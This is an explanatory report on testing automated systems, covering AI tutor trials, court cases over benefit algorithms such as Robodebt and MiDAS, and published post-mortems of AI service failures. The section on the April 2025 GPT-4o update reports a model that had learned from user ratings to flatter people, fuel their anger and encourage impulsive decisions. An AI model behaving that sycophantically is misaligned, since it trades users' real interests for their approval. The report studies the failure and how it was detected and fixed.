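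Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Teachers in half of the classes were asked to use Google's tutor in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, about 12 hours in total. Average scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few classes, and the reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49. Google helped run this test of its own product, but the team registered its plan in advance, which left less room to pick a flattering result. All the pupils came from 12 schools in one district (Ghahramani, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, 2026), so the result may not hold elsewhere.

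*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed low-performing pupils at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Pupils in the randomly chosen groups used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available to coach them without giving answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy achieves without AI. The implied gain for a pupil who took part actively for a full year was 0.14 standard deviations. Pupils seldom used the tutor and rarely discussed mathematics with it in any depth. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that the tutor was ready for keen pupils, but "most students don't use it that way".

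| Trial | How students met the tutor | Measure | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In lessons that a teacher led, for eight weeks | Mathematics scores | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | As an option in daily remedial sessions, for two years | Mathematics scores | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |

The gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee is most likely due to who decided when to use the tutor. In Sierra Leone, the teacher built lessons around it, and 69% of pupils took it up. In Tennessee, the decision was left to pupils who were already struggling with mathematics and may not have known what to ask. Other research supports this explanation. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal tested whether more support in using Khan Academy would raise learning in 83 Indian boarding schools that all had the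 software. They attribute the weak results of such software at scale to schools' difficulty in organising its use.

Still, the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure, including the pupils, the products and the usual quality of teaching. A new tool may also still be a novelty after eight weeks.

### Slow answers that may not carry over

An outcome trial measures the result a tool's owner wanted, which no accuracy check can do, but it takes a long time. Georgia State's students enrolled in 2016, and the six-year graduation figures run to 2022. Wisconsin has to wait more than four years to learn whether a pupil in grade 8 graduated on time. Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring an earlier outcome. Perdomo and colleagues cite a one-year trial of dropout warnings in 73 schools, which found a small fall in chronic absence and no effect on suspensions or low grades. It ended too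 soon to measure graduation. The delay is a particular problem for AI tutors because developers may have replaced the model before the results appear.

Results can also depend on where a trial takes place. If the advising trial had taken place only at Georgia State, it would have shown a clear success. At the University of California, Riverside, students with a dedicated adviser were 5 percentage points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled after six years, though the evidence for that difference is weak. An average over many sites is a better guide for a university considering the programme, but it can hide the conditions under which the programme works.

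A trial that finds no effect does not by itself show whether the warning was wrong, nobody read it, or the help that followed was useless. The Swiss researchers could narrow down the cause because their software recorded every time a caseworker opened a forecast, and they could compare the advice with the choice. In Tennessee, pupils received Khan Academy and the AI tutor together, so their gain does not show what the tutor added.

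Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers a bonus for following the software's advice during a pilot. This would test whether the advice is good, although the result might not hold in an office that pays no bonus.

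## Court cases and official inquiries into benefit systems

Courts and public inquiries can force an agency to hand over documents and make its officials testify under oath. But researchers who check a tool's accuracy or run a trial usually depend on the tool's owner for access. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme received more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to extracts in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

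### Robodebt: a year's income spread over every fortnight

Robodebt was meant to recover money that Australia had overpaid to welfare recipients since the 2010–11 financial year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. Recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depends on that fortnight's earnings, but the tax office supplied yearly totals. If the yearly total did not match the reported earnings and the recipient could not explain the difference, which often required payslips that were years old, the software spread the yearly total evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

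Take an invented woman who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, and dividing this by 26 gives $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. The software then calculates

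overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450

false debt = 13 × $450 = $5,850

She received $6,500 in benefits, all of it rightly, and the agency demands nine-tenths of it back.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. A man who claims all year and earns an undeclared $200 every second fortnight should lose $50 each time, or $650 in total. His average is $100 a fortnight, which is within the allowance, so the software finds no debt. The method is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly vary. According to an article on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy, written by an expert who reported to the Commission, this excludes many people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. This is a specification mismatch, because the law required earnings to be assessed for each fortnight and the software used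 a yearly average.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That averages about $4,000 per person.

The government started and continued the scheme despite repeated warnings. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that oversight agencies held several inquiries and that a tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases. The Commission also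 criticised the bodies that should have caught the problem, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Commissioner Catherine Holmes found it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been" in whether the scheme was legal.

A tribunal ruling applied only to the case it decided, so the department could cancel one person's debt, decline to appeal and go on averaging everyone else's income. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when a test case in the Federal Court led the government to concede that such a debt was unlawful. The government later refunded what it had collected. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in 2020 to settle a class action, and a further A$475 million in 2025. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister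 of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### MiDAS: fraud findings without evidence of intent

Michigan's unemployment agency wanted to find fraudulent claims and recover the money. In October 2013 it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling from 2020, describes how a fully automated case proceeded:

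1. The software found a discrepancy between a claimant's file and what an employer had reported.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 days by post.
3. If no answer arrived in time, it recorded that the claimant had intentionally committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
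4. It sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it started to collect, first from tax refunds and then from wages.

Fraud requires intent, and the court found that the program had no way to establish whether a claimant had any. A person might miss the deadline to reply because she had moved or no longer used her online account. Patti Jo Cahoo collected benefits in the first half of 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and a year later, because she had not replied, it found that she had committed fraud. It billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

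According to vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, the plaintiffs also alleged that MiDAS averaged income by spreading a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $650 a week for six weeks and was then out of work for seven would appear to have earned $300 every week.

Staff could also decide cases, but they had to apply the same logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions that lead to a result. It was not always clear whether a person had been involved at all. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk. The software's log showed automatic changes of status within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. (Mendyk said that she had misreported her wages by mistake, though she later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency.)

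The best-known statistic about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. It comes from the state's first review of some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, as reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). According to the Associated Press (2017), the computer had made the reviewed findings. Other reviews covered different cases and found different error rates.

| Fraud findings examined | Share reversed |
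|---|---|
| Some of those made by the computer (first review, 2016) | 93% |
| Those that claimants had appealed (state auditor, 2016) | 92% |
| Those the agency reviewed in early 2017 | 47.5% |
| All 40,195 unappealed findings made by the computer alone | 85% |
| All 22,589 unappealed findings also handled by an investigator | 44% |

The auditor's figure comes from Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), and the 47.5% from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The last two rows, from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are the most informative because they cover every unappealed case from October 2013 to August 2015. Together,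 they imply that the agency reversed about 70% of 62,784 findings. The best estimate for fully automated findings is therefore 85%, slightly lower than the famous figure.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, claimants had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to commit fraud. The software had often detected a real overpayment but wrongly labelled it as fraud, which triggered the penalty. In other cases, the agency found that the claimant had not earned the reported wages in the weeks she claimed for, an error produced by averaging wages across weeks.

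The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human involvement helped, but those cases may have been different to begin with. An error rate of 44% is still high for findings of fraud.

Some officials had seen the problem. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a 2021 ruling in the same lawsuit by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, said she knew of no serious issues and that the system "did what we thought it was to do". She switched off automated fraud findings around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. That November, the US Department of Labor concluded that the practice had broken federal rules.

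Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million after its review and passed a law against fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could also sue the state for damages. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement, which the Court of Claims gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

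Only a small share of those affected received money from the $20 million settlement. The agency said computer errors led to false accusations against about 40,000 people (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). The settlement covered only people whose money the state had taken without giving them a chance to be heard. Bridge Michigan (2024) puts their number at about 3,200, so the average payment was about $6,250 before legal fees.

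### Idaho and Arkansas: formulas for care

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home or in the community, so they don't have to live in an institution. An assessor visits, fills in a form of about six pages and enters the answers into a program. The program starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) gives the example of a woman whose calculation began at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and then made further adjustments.

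Several people sued after the state cut their budgets in 2011. The court blocked the cuts and made the state disclose how it had calculated them. The plaintiffs' lawyers then learned how the state had built the formula. It had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Another 643 had identity numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems, and others were incomplete or implausible, including one with a budget of $24 million. Staff loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733 of them.

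The formula therefore used 21% of the original records, and the other 79% were lost. The court says that 66% went unused, which is close to the share lost after the state had removed the 1,300 plainly wrong records.

Idaho replied that the remaining sample was statistically significant. But even a large sample is unrepresentative if the missing records differ from the others. The state's own analyst found that one region, which includes Caldwell, had substantially fewer records than its size warranted, probably because it had changed how it kept them. A formula fitted to such data may misjudge people in that region. The court also inferred from the number of known errors that there were others nobody had found.

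The state's own officials estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, or roughly 360 to 540 of the about 3,600 people in the programme. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than his budget, but that average gives no information about the participants whose budgets were too small. The state had never checked how many such participants there were, and it had not recalibrated the formula each year, although it knew it should. A manager testified that the state had meant to test the formula regularly but had stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

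The court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. It ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers to plan improvements and regular tests. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), the state agreed to finish a new system by 2020, the judge set a final deadline of 2022, and the work was still incomplete in 2024.

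Nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed until 2016, when the state introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment. Some people lost a large part of their care. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32. The lawsuits that followed revealed that a contractor's software did not account properly for diabetes, and that a coding error for cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. These are implementation errors, because the software did not carry out the method its designers had described. A state judge struck down the rule in 2018, but on the ground that Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the change.

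### Grant checks in South Africa and childcare benefits in the Netherlands

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online. The social security agency then checks their income automatically against bank accounts and government databases. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (High Court of South Africa, 2025) records that approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. The checks cannot explain all of that drop, because the government lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 a month at the same time. It later raised the limit to R624.

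The bank check compares deposits into an account with the limit, but it does not identify what the money is for. An applicant with no income who borrows R700 from her sister therefore appears too well off. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), legal scholar Mark Gaffley gives loans and money held for someone else as examples of deposits that are not income. The check's target is deposits, but the construct it is meant to measure is the means to support oneself.

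The databases could also be out of date. The organisations that brought the case cited a research unit's 2021 estimate that the unemployment data were one to two years old, and that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people were refused as a result. The unit derived the 4.5 million figure from the age of the data and the rate at which people change jobs, not from a count of wrong refusals. The National Treasury argued that no other method could verify income as reliably, and that a grant of this size needs protection against fraud and waste.

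In January 2025 the High Court declared the online-only rule, the bank checks and the database checks unconstitutional. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury told the judges that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The judges asked whether an online system unfairly excludes people without phones or internet access. They had not given judgment by 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving R370 a month (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

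In the Netherlands, the tax authority pursued suspected fraud in childcare benefits for years. It often demanded that parents repay an entire year's benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. It also used a risk model to select applications for closer checks, and the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The model affected whom officials examined, but the ruinous repayment demands came from the officials' strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many fell deeply into debt. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. It promised each affected parent at least €30,000 in compensation.

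### Appeals as feedback

Appeals are one of the few ways an agency can learn from the people it has wronged. But appeal results, like loan repayments, exist for only some cases, so the agency cannot tell from them alone how often it was wrong in the others.

A lack of appeals is weak evidence that decisions were right, although agencies tend to treat it as proof. In Michigan, where records allow a rare check, appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7%. When the agency later reviewed the other 62,784, it reversed about 70% of them. Many people had learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline, and the notices left out the option to appeal late for a good reason.

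Appealing on time did not always stop the agency from collecting. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in the state case, received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015, then declared its findings "null and void" three months later.

A low success rate is just as hard to interpret. The groups that challenged South Africa's grant system told the appeal court that the agency rejects 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Applicants could not submit new evidence, so the rejections do not show that the original decisions were mostly correct, as they might if the appeals had allowed a fresh look at each case. Someone refused because of an outdated employment record could not send proof that she had lost the job, so the appeal would repeat the original error. The government conceded in court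 that the procedure was too narrow.

Idaho had a source of feedback on its budget formula but removed it. Staff used to reconsider a budget if a participant objected, and they increased 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with inadequate budgets were more likely to object, so 62% is not the formula's overall error rate, but it should have prompted an investigation. Instead, the state ended these reconsiderations. Participants could still appeal, but they had to provide documents about health and safety, a standard the state had never defined. The state gave no reasons for refusals, and it did not let people use the booklet with their own test scores at a hearing, because a publisher held the copyright. A service coordinator testified that none of her clients could manage an appeal without help.

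### Reviewers who could not change the result

Participants in the laboratory experiments on human review could overrule the system but often trusted it too much, whereas officials in these cases sometimes could not overrule it. An Idaho hearing officer could confirm a decision or send it back to the person who had made it, but could not raise a budget. Arkansas nurses who had once set patients' hours of care themselves told patients that the computer now decided. In Michigan, an examiner who followed the logic trees had to find fraud when a claimant did not answer a questionnaire, regardless of her own judgment of the claimant.

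Michigan's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that examiners review the software's proposed decisions but get a manager's approval if they disagreed. This makes it easier to agree than to object, especially for an examiner with a long queue of cases. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. That reluctance may have protected some people from false findings. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would have helped little in any of these offices unless they also had the authority to act on their doubts.

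### Policy choice or technical fault

People disagree about whether software caused these failures or merely carried out what governments wanted. One way to tell is to imagine careful clerks applying the same written rule by hand. A clerk would also have billed the woman in the Robodebt example for $5,850, and a Michigan clerk would have recorded fraud for every unanswered questionnaire. In Arkansas, however, clerks who followed the intended method would have given people with cerebral palsy the right number of hours of care.

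Those who blame policy can point to decisions that officials made knowingly. Australia went ahead with its system despite legal advice against it. In Michigan, the agency alone controlled the logic trees. It rejected its consultants' suggestions to have examiners review decisions and to explain the accusation clearly on the questionnaire, and it dropped the warning that a failure to reply would count as fraud. Money may have been a motive. The state fund that receives penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, Michigan Public reported, and legislators took $10 million from it to balance the budget. In South Africa, the government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify for the SRD grant but budgeted for about 8 million. The High Court judge found that the design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people (Roberts,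 2026, *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*).

The case for technical fault is strongest in Arkansas and Idaho, where the courts did not need to find that anyone intended the errors. It also has some force in Michigan. Geskey and a colleague looked into a complaint that the agency treated all overpayments as fraud, and the colleague testified that they "did not find that to be the case". Moffet-Massey said that automated decisions of this kind were unprecedented and that staff had no reason to think them unlawful. Automation also allowed a bad rule to do more harm, because a clerk who has to write each accusation herself may notice that the tenth claimant in a row has moved house, and she cannot process thousands of cases overnight.

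On the evidence, policy choices explain most of the harm in Australia and Michigan, and a coding error explains much of it in Arkansas. Idaho is in between, because the bad records were not deliberate but officials chose to build a formula on what was left of them and not to test it. In South Africa, the answer depends partly on what the government wanted. The checks failed if the aim was to pay only eligible people. If the aim was to stay within a budget for 8 million, the checks worked and the objection is to the goal, as it is with the care programme that may have aimed only to cut spending.

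### What never reaches a court

A lawsuit requires someone who notices the harm, can connect it to the system and finds a lawyer. People who lose a small amount may not think it worthwhile, and those who were overpaid will not sue. Courts therefore see severe failures, mostly wrongful refusals and demands for repayment. Nobody has a matching count of benefit systems that work well. The assessment that Idaho chose for its replacement system is used in 20 other states and the District of Columbia, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). The Idaho dispute does not show how often the assessment leads to a wrong budget there.

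Court rulings can also leave technical questions open, because judges decide legal ones. The Idaho court found the formula unreliable but did not decide between two experts who disagreed about how to fix it. In FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that two Michigan supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. The four plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate. The judges expressly left open whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, and did not need to consider how often the fraud findings were wrong. Settlements can end fact-finding even earlier, because an agency that settles no longer has to explain in court how its system worked.

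## Companies' own records of failures in AI services

When a software service fails, the engineers who run it often write a post-mortem that describes what happened and when, how many users had trouble, what caused the failure and what the company will change. Most post-mortems stay inside the company, but some firms publish theirs. The engineers can consult the code, the logs and the colleagues who made the decisions, while people who challenged benefit systems often needed a court order to get that kind of access.

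Many post-mortems describe failures that users and monitoring software notice quickly because they produce errors. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 14 July 2026 a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to too few servers. Pages stopped loading, engineers reversed the change, and the service recovered in about 40 minutes. Another OpenAI (2026) write-up describes a settings update that disrupted logins and other functions on 25 July, first for 51 minutes and then for 34. Detection takes much longer when a service keeps answering but its answers get worse.

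### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the change to training. In one stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, and several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened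 its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Invented scores show how a change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

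Before the release, staff ran the new version on sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of these tests measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users, and the first group seemed to like it. But the A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. This was partly the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to get good ratings would probably get them in the test too.

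The only warning came from some expert testers, who talked to the model and said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI put the favourable numbers ahead of their impressions and released the update because trial users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

This is a specification mismatch, because the target was a user's approval of an answer and the construct was whether the answer served the user well. By Sunday 27 April, after monitoring early use for two days, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when trial results look good. Previously, the tests that could block a release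 mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

A test for sycophancy does not catch other behaviours that training rewards by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, beginning with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The company had unknowingly rewarded such metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. No drop in a test score or jump in a training measure pointed engineers to the cause. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A feedback loop in training then spread the metaphors to other modes. Unlike the goblin metaphors, the effects of a reward that slightly favoured overconfident medical advice would be harmful and hard to search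 for.

### Three bugs in the servers that run Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the worse answers to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long inputs. A routine change to how the company spread work across servers increased the errors on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong place. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. An error that affects a small share of requests can reach many people. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 messages would have a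 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual errors were less random, because once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some people therefore got a series of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second bug was a wrong setting that engineers introduced on 25 August to servers with one type of chip. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should rarely appear. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected two larger models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

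The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. A language model chooses each next word from the candidates with the highest probabilities, and Anthropic's servers used a fast approximate method to find those candidates. With certain settings, the compiler bug made this method return completely wrong ones. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, in which the most probable word sometimes disappeared. The workaround unintentionally hid the compiler bug. In late August they fixed what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time, and the result could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected one small model, Haiku 3.5, and suspects that it affected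 two others. It did not publish the share of requests affected by the second or third bug.

All three are implementation errors, and the company's tests missed them partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a working model solves 80% of the 1,000 tasks in a test. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and halves the success rate on them, the expected score drops from 80% to 79.7%, while chance alone can move a single result by about 2.5 points either way. Detecting such a drop reliably would take about 250,000 tasks before the change and as many after it. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, where routing errors can affect the test results.

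Complaints didn't reveal the cause either, because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms and the reports looked like random variation. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody at first connected the increase with that day's change to the servers. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

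### When the product around the model is at fault

Complaints about Claude returned in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes to Claude Code and related products built around the model. This time, the model and the servers were working properly.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent |
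| Old reasoning deleted after an hour without activity | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to a session | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | A 3% drop on one of the broader tests |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, after internal tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits. It thought the trade was worthwhile until users said it wasn't. Most people kept the medium setting even after the company made the alternative easier to see, so an analyst who looked only at settings might have concluded that they were content.

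The second was an implementation error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasoning behind each edit is available at later steps. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once when someone returned to an idle session, but it kept doing so for the rest of the session, leaving the model with less and less of its earlier reasoning. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The faulty code had passed reviews by people and by software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and staff needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They later used two models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had all the relevant files, and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

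The third change added an instruction for the model to write at most 25 words between tool uses and usually at most 100 in its final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time, ran a wider set of tests and found the 3% drop.

OpenAI trusted its users' ratings too much, whereas Anthropic took weeks to act on complaints that turned out to be right. The form of the feedback probably explains part of the difference. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer. Anthropic credits its fixes to people who sent reports through the product or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

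### How far to trust a company's account of its own failure

A company's post-mortem is usually good evidence about causes. An outsider probably could not have discovered, for example, that a workaround from December 2024 was hiding a compiler bug. Embarrassing admissions, such as OpenAI's acknowledgment that it overruled its testers, are also fairly credible.

Claims that favour the company deserve more caution, because outsiders can rarely check them. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. However, it had intentionally lowered the default effort setting, knowing this would slightly reduce quality. The claim is consistent with that change only if "models" excludes the product's settings, a distinction that matters little to users.

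Companies also choose which failures to explain, and when. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share as much technical detail as it did in 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement on sycophancy "relatively thin", but compared the longer one it published later to a good post-mortem of an outage. The consultant Rajesh Jethwa, writing in the trade publication LeadDev, welcomed Anthropic's 2026 account but noted that it appeared about seven weeks after the first change. Users had already noticed the problems in all these cases. We therefore learn little from published accounts about failures that users never noticed, or that a company fixed before anyone complained.

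The law does little to fill that gap. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare how recent laws define AI incidents in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harms such as death, major disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights, and California's law focuses on catastrophic risks. An AI service that wrote worse computer code for a month would be unlikely to qualify under either law. They also note that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which established high-risk fields collect routinely.

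### Nine days of wrong answers from a search index

The amiodarone alert described earlier failed silently because it stopped appearing for some patients. An AI service can also fail silently while giving everybody an answer. Many services first search a collection of documents and then have a language model write an answer from the results. The search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text:

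1. An embedding model converts every document into a list of numbers and stores the lists in an index.
2. When someone asks a question, a query encoder converts the question into a list of the same length.
3. The search calculates how similar the question's list is to each document's and returns a fixed number of the closest documents.
4. The language model writes an answer from those documents.

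The usual measure in step 3 is cosine similarity. For a question q and a document d it is

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

where q · d means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two lists when drawn as arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The index and the query encoder must use the same embedding model, because each model turns meaning into numbers differently. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company where a scheduled job rebuilt the index with a newer embedding model while the query encoder kept the old one.

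In an invented example, each text is encoded as just two numbers. The old encoder uses the first number for money and the second for health, and the new encoder does the reverse. A customer asks about refunds, and the old encoder turns the question into (1, 0). In the new index, the refund policy is (0.1, 0.9) and a vaccination leaflet is (0.9, 0.1). The question's similarity is 0.11 to the refund policy and 0.99 to the leaflet, so the language model receives the leaflet and has to answer the refund question from it.

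Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a mismatch scrambles them less neatly. In the company's system, the average similarity between questions and the documents returned fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned the usual number of documents, because it returns the closest ones however distant they are, and the language model still wrote fluent answers. Ordinary monitoring missed the problem because it checks whether each part responds, how fast and with how many errors. The service gave answers based on irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user's complaint led to an investigation.

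The original fault was an implementation error, and it lasted because feedback was missing. A simple alarm on the average similarity could have caught it, since a fall to 0.41 would have immediately crossed the 0.62 threshold that Paul and Nandy used in their own tests. But to set up such an alarm, someone has to think of measuring the connection between two parts that both seem to be working.

### Four sets of incidents

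A few vivid cases cannot show how often failures go unnoticed. Four studies have counted incidents, and their results differ in large part because the researchers chose incidents in different ways.

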